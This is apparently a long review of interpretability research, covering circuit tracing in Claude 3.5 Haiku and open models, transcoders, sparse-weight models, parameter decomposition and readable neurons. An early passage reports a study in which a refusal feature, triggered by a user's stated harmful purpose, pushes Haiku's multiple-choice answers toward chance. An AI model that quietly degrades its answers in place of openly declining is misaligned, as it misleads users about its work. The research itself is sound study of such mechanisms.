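Kamath and colleagues confirmed that Haiku's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on attention heads that attend to its "correct answer" feature. When they weakened the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, Haiku's answer changed.

In November 2025, Goel and colleagues built on this finding to explain why Haiku gives wrong answers when a user states a harmful purpose. Stating such a purpose cut its accuracy on their 129 questions from 100 per cent to 48.1 per cent. The heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the errors did not all come from a later layer reversing a correct choice.

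Something was therefore interfering with the heads' attention scores. Normally, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer interacts with the "correct answer" feature and raises the right option's score. After a harmful statement, a feature for refusing and offering an alternative also becomes active. It interacts with features that detect harm in the options, which lowers the score. In one of these heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

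As a result, the right and wrong options often received similar scores. This fits Haiku's accuracy, which was about chance level. If Haiku had reliably withheld the right answer, its accuracy would have been close to zero.

Suppressing the refusal feature only in the input that determines where some middle-layer heads attend restored accuracy to 93 per cent, as much as suppressing it outright did. This is good evidence that the feature works through attention. The group was less sure why making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help, but suspected that Haiku's assessment of harm was spread over many features and layers. It also did not know whether the mechanism arose during Haiku's training as an assistant or already existed in the base model. The group found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but described all of this work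 as preliminary.

### The same heads on ordinary text

These studies explain what a head does during one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined two of the Haiku heads from this research on a wide range of text. One of the heads that measure line width has at least three unrelated jobs, since it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The researchers expected it to link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attended strongly only up to 1986. This limit was not apparent from the individual examples.

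None of the texts that most strongly activated one of the answer-selecting heads contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, and choosing an answer is one case of this. The group thought that the head probably had a single general function, but wrote that this account was "nowhere near a complete description".

The group also wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, a particular head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, the pattern was hard to make out, and some examples that activated the head had nothing to do with places. An explanation with a nearly perfect score on the 185 sentences would still have missed much of what the head does.

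Because attention heads have several functions, it is harder to build up an account of a whole model one behaviour at a time. Researchers can't cross a head off once they have explained its role in one behaviour, since it may need a new explanation for the next.

### What made these behaviours tractable

Gurnee's group recommends studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, that are common in its training data and that are easy to check. Line breaking meets all three conditions. A short program can label every token with the correct count and width, and can generate as many new examples as needed. Nobody can write a similar program to label how harmful each option in a question is.

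How often a behaviour occurs in training seems to matter a great deal. T-Tech found that GPT-2 XL predicted only 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 64 per cent. It attributed such differences mainly to training data. Lieberum and colleagues likewise suggested that only the largest Chinchilla model could match answers to letters because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data. Rarity might also explain why that model's attention heads were so closely tied to the letters A to D. But the Chinchilla study came before large feature dictionaries and attribution graphs, so the clearer results for line breaking could be due to better tools, an easier behaviour or both.

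Although the line-break study examined an easy behaviour, it still shows that a production model can contain a mechanism that people can follow, that works over a wide range of inputs and that predicts surprising mistakes. This is progress from the Chinchilla study, which had much less success on new inputs, although Haiku was a lightweight model and already a year old.

The choice of behaviour limits what the study can show about the rest of the model. Google DeepMind's team guessed that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules. If that is right, researchers who look for behaviours that models perform well and that are easy to measure will mostly find the legible part, however large the rest is. Of the behaviours described here, harmful framing bears most directly on safety, and its explanation is much less complete than the one for line breaking. None of these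 studies drew behaviours at random from ordinary use, so they cannot show how much of a model can be explained this way.

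## Open replications of circuit tracing

Anthropic has not released Haiku or its transcoder, so outsiders who want to check the method have had to rebuild it for open-weight models. People use "replication" for three different results. The first is getting the tool to run on another model, which shows that the method does not depend on Anthropic's software. The second is finding the same mechanism in that model, which is evidence that the original finding was not peculiar to Claude. The third is explaining behaviour that nobody had explained before. This extends coverage, which matters most for the ambitious programme.

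### The released tools

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of the same name that builds an attribution graph from a single prompt, displays the graph for labelling, and lets the user change features while the model runs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions in a browser for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

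The library is not a fully independent replication because, according to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The research group EleutherAI separately released its own program for making the graphs, called Attribute, and Goodfire built a version for internal use.

Each model also needs its own transcoders, so outsiders can study only the models that have them. Hanna's group trained transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and the Qwen3 family up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page lists about 164,000 features for each layer of that model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

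| Open model | Single-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Two sets, one with 2.5 million features |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Not in this release |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | About 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer | About 256,000 or 512,000 features |
| Gemma 3, 4B, 12B and 27B | About 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer | Not in this release |

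McDougall's group charts the reconstruction error but doesn't give a single number for each model to compare with Haiku's 21.7 per cent. It adds that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. A bug also inflated the error nodes in some early graphs made with skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output. The bug affected graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Decode Research, which now maintains circuit-tracer, corrected it in January 2026.

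### Findings that reappeared, and findings that changed

Hanna and colleagues found the same two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, a far weaker model than Haiku. They then repeated Anthropic's swap of Texas for California. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original activity. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 0.30.

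They also reproduced the separation between a concept and the language that expresses it. Gemma continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the group forced the Spanish features to −2 times their normal activity, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", which is still about basketball but in English. As in the Haiku experiments, both interventions pushed features well outside their normal range.

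In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint assessment of results from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. They report that replications reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. The Dallas graph contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important parts of the circuit.

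The assessment also describes mechanisms that look different depending on the method used to study them. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network that adds modulo 113. Attribution graphs for addition did not show this structure. They contained features for particular combinations of inputs, as if the model looked up the answers in a table. A transcoder is trained to preserve information but not geometry, so it can split one smooth structure into many separate features, as happened with Haiku's character-counting curve.

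Goodfire tested its version on a behaviour that researchers had already explained in GPT-2 by studying attention heads and MLP layers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. One useful feature in Goodfire's graph was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers over smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. Together, the features formed a collection of narrow rules of thumb that differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. They were probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders learn.

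These discrepancies limit what can be concluded from matching graphs. If transcoders tend to turn smooth computations into lookup tables, they will do so in both Gemma and Claude, and the two graphs will agree because they share that distortion. The swap to Sacramento is better evidence because Gemma itself produced the answer.

### Cross-layer against single-layer transcoders

Open models also let researchers compare transcoder designs directly. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compared many transcoders trained on GPT-2 small, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, by scoring their graphs on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally got higher replacement scores, meaning that errors accounted for less of the influence on the output, but single-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". Results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar. McDougall and colleagues likewise found that cross-layer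 graphs of an acronym prompt in Gemma 3 1B needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence.

This advantage has to be weighed against evidence that cross-layer transcoders can skip steps the model actually takes. The replacement score does not detect this failure, because a shortcut made entirely of features counts as explained.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further so that replacing all of the model's MLP layers with them at once would change its predictions less. This reduced the KL divergence between the original and new predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it did not make the model with transcoders easier to trace. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the share of variance left unexplained stayed close to 23 per cent.

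### Using graphs to detect mistakes in reasoning

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested whether attribution graphs could reveal incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning, a task outside the original case studies. They trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and made a graph for each reasoning step. They then trained a classifier to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones using statistics from each graph, such as the number of active features, how densely they were connected, and how confident the model was in its output.

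The group compared this classifier with methods that used only the model's output scores or its ordinary activations. In the table, 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking.

| Task | Classifier using graphs | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs evidently contained information that the alternatives did not capture, but not enough to detect errors reliably. To catch 95 per cent of the incorrect steps, the classifier would also flag 37 per cent of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80 per cent in the school problems. The signs of an error differed greatly between types of task. Simple probes on the activations scored only 53 to 56, close to chance, so a better-designed probe might narrow the gap.

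The classifier uses the general shape of a graph, not the meaning of its features, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues also used their analysis to choose individual features to change, and in exploratory tests these changes corrected faulty reasoning. This result is more relevant to ambitious interpretability than the classifier is. They describe the method as a scientific instrument that takes too much computation for routine checking.

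### A plan for one word, but not for a line

The most thorough tests of graphs on open models are in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. This work also has a link to Anthropic, since Ameisen works there and Hanna took part as a Fellow. In the graph for "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". To check whether this intermediate step was real, Hanna and Ameisen took cases in which a Qwen3 model had wrongly chosen "a" and raised the features for the planned noun to five times their normal activity. The models then chose "an" much more often, whereas raising random features did not help. The effect became much weaker when all other features were held fixed so that the noun features could act only directly on the output, which means that part of the effect passed through other features, as the graph implied.

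The equivalent test for rhyme gave a mixed result. For couplets, the graphs of the larger Qwen3 models suggest the following mechanism:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. As the line nears its end, features that recognise this become active.
3. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line.
4. Features for the rhyming sound there activate similar features in the second line, which promote a word that rhymes.

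To test the mechanism, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a moderate success, given that even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention.

The researchers then tested whether the intervention also changed the earlier words in the line to fit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each. The features controlled the last word, but the words before it were not chosen to lead to that ending in particular. In Haiku's carrot couplet, by contrast, the planned word influenced the phrase leading up to it.

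This result extends circuit tracing to another model more than it represents a failed replication. Circuit tracing revealed how a different model rhymes, and interventions confirmed much of the account. But the result also shows that an explanation of Claude does not necessarily apply to another model, even for the same task. Within the Qwen3 family, the mechanism for choosing "a" or "an" did not extend to rhyme either, and tests on choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful.

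### New subjects, and attention

Other groups have applied circuit tracing to reasoning models and to images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses it to study why a reasoning model writes "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. The features that contributed most to "Wait" were ones that promote words of this kind, and some of them received input from features that were active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. This identifies the immediate cause of "Wait" but seems to leave open what error, if any, the model had detected. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B's processing of images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits.

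These studies cover more subjects, but they do not show what share of a model's ordinary behaviour the graphs can explain. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that nobody had systematically used circuits to study refusal, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning, although individual cases had been studied in Haiku. Researchers also did not know how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of a task.

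The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has worked on another gap in ordinary graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed. The team replaces both attention and MLP layers with sparse components. The attention replacement, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), divides the work of a layer's heads among many small units, only some of which are active at once. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. In the Dallas graph, for example, a user can select an attention unit and see which pairs of features led it to attend from one word to another (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

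This gives outsiders a tool for questions that the first Haiku graphs could not answer. However, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters had been dead, meaning they contributed nothing. The outputs of attention layers occupy only a small part of the available space, and the random starting values did not account for this. Starting the units inside the occupied part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

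### What a graph costs

Once the transcoders exist, making a graph takes little compute. Circuit-tracer can be used to study Gemma 2 2B on the free version of Google Colab, an online programming service, and Hanna's group recommends up to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory for larger models. The experiments on the Qwen3 family took about one day on a single H200 chip and used around 3 terabytes of disk space.

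Training transcoders takes much more compute, especially if they are cross-layer. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs separate output weights for every layer it can write to. In a 20-layer model, features in the first layer write to 20 layers and those in the second to 19, for a total of 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 pairs of source and target layers. A 60-layer model has 1,830 pairs. Tripling the depth multiplies these weights almost ninefold, even if the number of features per layer and the width of the model stay the same.

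McDougall's group used sparse calculations to make compute grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows quadratically. They spread the weights over many chips and started from trained single-layer dictionaries to save time. Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so researchers usually generate activations as they need them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.

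Graphs take more computation for longer prompts, because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length and the number of possible connections between them grows with the square of that length. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether code from Gemma 2 2B is correct, keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. By contrast, the misbehaviour that Anthropic's investigators want to explain can involve long exchanges and the use of outside tools. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and their co-authors listed building graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

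People still do much of the interpretation. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the developer of a method for grouping features describes annotating activations by hand over several days in a first experiment. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a method that uses language models to label and group features. The method produced useful annotations on 15 reference graphs from one model, although it ignored where features occurred and how they influenced one another. It could also search for interesting graphs without being told what to look for. This could reduce the labour considerably, but someone still has to test whether each annotated graph accurately describes the model.

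### The largest open models

The largest open model in a published circuit-tracing study appears to be Qwen3-14B. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described their work as the largest study of feature circuits on open models. Gemma Scope 2 includes single-layer transcoders for a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration explores safety-relevant features in it. However, the availability of transcoders does not mean that anyone has traced and tested the model's circuits.

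Qwen3-14B was far from the frontier at the end of 2026. It was more than a year old, and the trillion-parameter models that Cammarata discusses are about 70 times its size. The gap in ability matters as much, because it kept Hanna and Ameisen from studying the more complicated kinds of planning found in Haiku, such as working backwards from a user's suggested answer. Qwen3-14B and the smaller models struggled with them.

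The gap exists partly because there have been few attempts. Hanna and Ameisen blame the lack of open transcoders for large models, which few organisations can afford to train. Google DeepMind can, but its team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The lack of larger open studies is therefore weak evidence that circuit tracing would fail on a frontier model, but it means that outsiders still cannot repeat the work behind any claim of success there.

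## Models trained or decomposed to have simple circuits

Transcoders imitate a language model with simpler parts and leave the model itself unchanged. Some error always remains, and the imitation may not work in the same way as the original. Two other methods work with the weights directly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models with so few connections that a person can follow them. Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere split the weights of an ordinary model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. So far, both methods have worked only on small models.

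### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly the whole residual stream. Gao's group started with an ordinary transformer and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Because each neuron has only a few connections, the model has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

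The group trained the models on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. It wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, the group gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a single neuron or a number that a layer reads or writes. An optimiser chose which nodes to switch off, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average value over the training text, the stricter form of mean ablation. The group kept the smallest circuit that reached an error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

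The group did the same with a dense model that predicted code equally well. At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### Matching a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this as follows:

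1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for the first neuron's signal, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

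The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit accounts for a sizable part of what they do. Gao's group thought someone could have found the circuit without any examples of the task.

The circuit for counting brackets is less tidy. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the group left out of its description have another 1,217. The group thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. That is a problem for explaining a whole model, because nobody has a list of all its tasks. The explanation did predict another mistake besides the one with long lists. The model averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make it close a simple list with two brackets, and they did.

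Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task. They switched off one weight at a time and had a language model describe the places where predictions changed. Then, on new text, they restored the weight only where the description applied and checked whether this undid most of the damage. In Gao's sparse model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled reliably passed. In two models with the same design, one sparse and one dense, the rates were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description. The descriptions that passed also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

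### What simplicity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero simplifies circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both simplicity and prediction. OpenAI's post *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* took this to suggest that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. However, Gao's group found it hard to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described that as a challenge.

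Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible units that can skip scattered zeros manage about 60 trillion. Gao's group expects better software to narrow the gap but not close it, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

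Limiting the number of active neurons may be more efficient than limiting connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. They looked for circuits behind 15 predictions, and 14 of these needed no more than 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Across 35 models, they estimated that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. The estimate is encouraging, but it extrapolates from very small models. The circuits leave out attention, and each explains just one prediction.

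### The comparison with GPT-2

Gao's main evidence of progress in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is that his group's circuits are much smaller than GPT-2 small's names circuit, whose heads have 1,664 channels in total. Better methods probably explain only part of this difference. Wang's group counted whole heads, even if most of a head's channels did nothing for the task. GPT-2 small was also trained on ordinary text rather than simplified code, and matching a quotation mark is easier than finding two names and discarding the one that appears twice. The 16-fold reduction is a fairer measure of what sparse training achieves because it compares two models on the same tasks with the same pruning method.

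Gao concedes that his group also built its models to be interpretable. The evidence for his guess that the methods will extend to existing models comes from "bridges," which convert a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model at the same depth, and back. The group placed a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. It trained the bridges and the sparse model together to make the converted activations match the real ones, and to make a run that began in one model and crossed to the other give nearly the same output as the dense model.

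In a test on four-layer models, the group changed the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. When a bridge carried this change into the dense model, the probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results link a readable part of the sparse model to a direction that influences the dense one. They do not show that the dense model computes that direction in the same way, and the group calls them preliminary.

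### Small circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can also produce an explanation that is simple and wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. Drori then tested pruning on an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, although nothing in training should have taught the model to do it. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun, which the model could do, had about 10 nodes.

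Another of Drori's tasks was a simplified version of the names task. After "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", for example, the model should write "her". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so they relied on a shortcut that does not explain how the full model behaves.

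Drori set excluded nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training, and it is weaker against the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes that the full model went on to make.

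A commenter on Drori's post, who works on decomposing weights, suggested how pruning goes wrong. Suppose node X adds 5 points to the right answer's score and node Y subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so neither looks important, but removing only one would change the score a lot. Among thousands of nodes, an optimiser can find many such combinations and get almost any result from the few nodes that remain. The commenter proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly unimportant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

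### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that this is a natural place to look, since training encodes mechanisms in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, estimates which components matter most for each input, and trains those few to reproduce the model's output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more practical by using simpler components and random ablations. The last two papers mainly studied toy models.

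Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, or subcomponent, detects one direction, v, in its input and writes another, u, to its output. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't account for. Suppose a layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input is (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Italy. One piece can detect France and write (2, 1), while another detects Italy and writes (1, 3). The two pieces add up to the whole matrix, but an input about France needs only the first. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, so the method can handle superposition.

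A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the group multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. If g = 0, then m = r, so the piece can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should not change. The group sets r at random in some runs. In others, an adversary searches for the values that change the output most, which exposes pieces that only seem unimportant because they cancel out. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

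- the change in the model's output when r is random
- the change when the adversary chooses r
- the total importance of all the pieces, so that each input needs only a few
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important often, which encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs
- the size of Δ

### What the decomposition recovered

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, or 28 million without its token vectors. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. With every piece on and Δ removed, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82 per cent of its training. That figure fell to 27 per cent when the unneeded pieces were turned down at random, and to between 8 and 12 per cent when they were removed. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10 per cent when it replaced the activations at just one layer, though the two models are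 too different for a close comparison.

The method avoids some of the problems with transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features. The method also works on attention layers, where a single mechanism can span several heads. For example, one pair of pieces makes many heads in a layer attend to recent tokens.

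The decomposition is less reliable when r is chosen adversarially. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging values of r, and 40.2 after 320 steps, so the supposedly unimportant pieces could still severely damage the output. The group does not want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would normally cancel out, but it thinks a much better result is possible.

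One example shows how much a small circuit can omit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning found a six-piece circuit that raised this to 0.895. The pieces formed two paths, one carrying the fact that a princess is female and the other the fact that a pronoun often follows "lost". When the adversary controlled the pieces outside this circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit needed 150 pieces to withstand the adversary reasonably well, with a probability of 0.443. The group did not try to understand all 150. Their graph shows how strongly the pieces influence one another but not what function they compute together, so even this simple prediction has no complete explanation.

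The group also edited one piece of the model by hand so that emoticons would end in "o". Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. The manual edit needed no training examples, but knowing the mechanism otherwise gave no clear advantage.

### Whether small models can help with large ones

Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao's group largely agrees about its own method, and considers it infeasible to train a frontier model with sparse weights or to fully explain an existing one with bridges.

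Parameter decomposition has no such obvious hardware limit, and it went from toy models to a small language model in little more than a year. But that language model was still the largest to be fully decomposed in July 2026, when Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for an approach that needs less compute in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They estimate that decomposition would have to scale up by several more orders of magnitude to reach frontier models. A trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times the size of that small language model.

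Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the weights a model uses for chosen inputs. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, this took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. They also applied the method to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. Python programmers usually abbreviate the software libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces specific to each abbreviation and swapped what those pieces wrote to the residual stream. The model then used "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its other predictions hardly changed. They tried only two pairs of pieces, so they did not pick this success from many attempts. The result is strong evidence that they had found the mechanism, although a memorised abbreviation is an easy target.

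Gao's group suggests saving computation in a similar way, by bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only for a subject such as deception or refusal. This could be useful for safety, but the saving comes from explaining less of the model, and the group accepts that it might not count as ambitious reverse-engineering.

The case for continuing with methods that cannot scale therefore depends on what we can learn from small models about frontier models. Gao's group would like to build a series of interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, then look for recurring mechanisms that might also exist in frontier models. The group has some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike, since both predict the same tokens poorly and similarly capable dense models also make the bracket mistake on long lists. But models can behave alike while using different mechanisms. Networks that add modulo 113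 can learn different mechanisms under different training settings, and Qwen3 models seem to rhyme differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model with very few connections might also learn a mechanism that a dense model would never use.

Small models have been more clearly useful for testing the tools that researchers use on large ones. Korznikov and colleagues knew exactly which neurons their model used, so they could check whether other methods recovered them. The average similarity between a transcoder's features and what the neurons write was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. This supports using transcoders for circuit tracing, although they recover the neurons only approximately. Researchers can also use adversarial ablation to check whether a tidy circuit has left out most of the computation. Neither result depends on large models having the same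 mechanisms as small ones, but Gao's hope of finding familiar mechanisms in frontier models does. None of these studies tested that hope on a frontier model.

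## Reading individual neurons in large models

Researchers turned to transcoders, sparse training and parameter decomposition because they believed that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to read. Cammarata, who helped establish that belief by co-writing *Zoom In*, argued in October 2026 that it was mostly wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents this as a working hypothesis about both image and language models. If he is right, researchers can trace circuits through the neurons themselves, without training a dictionary first and without reconstruction error in the MLP layers.

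### The early evidence, read again

The idea of superposition began with a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car signal across dog-detecting neurons so that later layers could recover it. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found nothing in the later layers that reads this combination of neurons. He now considers the circuit a case of ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

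He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks it detects a V shape that both have. A V-shape detector is easier to describe, but its activity still doesn't distinguish a cat from a car, so anyone tracing a circuit through it also has to find the neurons that do.

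InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata blames on the network's design and on weak tools. He retrained the network with later design improvements that were meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same neurons, so this is good evidence against arbitrary packing in these networks, though they only classify images.

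Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about neurons in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it responded to two unrelated things. A researcher could invent a link between almost any two meanings by adding enough intermediate steps, so the explanation is convincing only when the training record shows that the steps occurred in the proposed order. Cammarata reports that they did in every case he has checked.

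All of this is consistent with the toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions. The dispute is about whether the neurons of large networks do something similar. Even if every neuron has one meaning, the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A 50-layer model with four neurons per layer for each dimension of the stream has 200 times as many neurons as dimensions. The vectors those neurons write must overlap, so some connections between neurons will be accidental, as Anthropic found with transcoder features.

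### What counts as one job

A neuron in a recent language model usually multiplies two weighted sums:

activity = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

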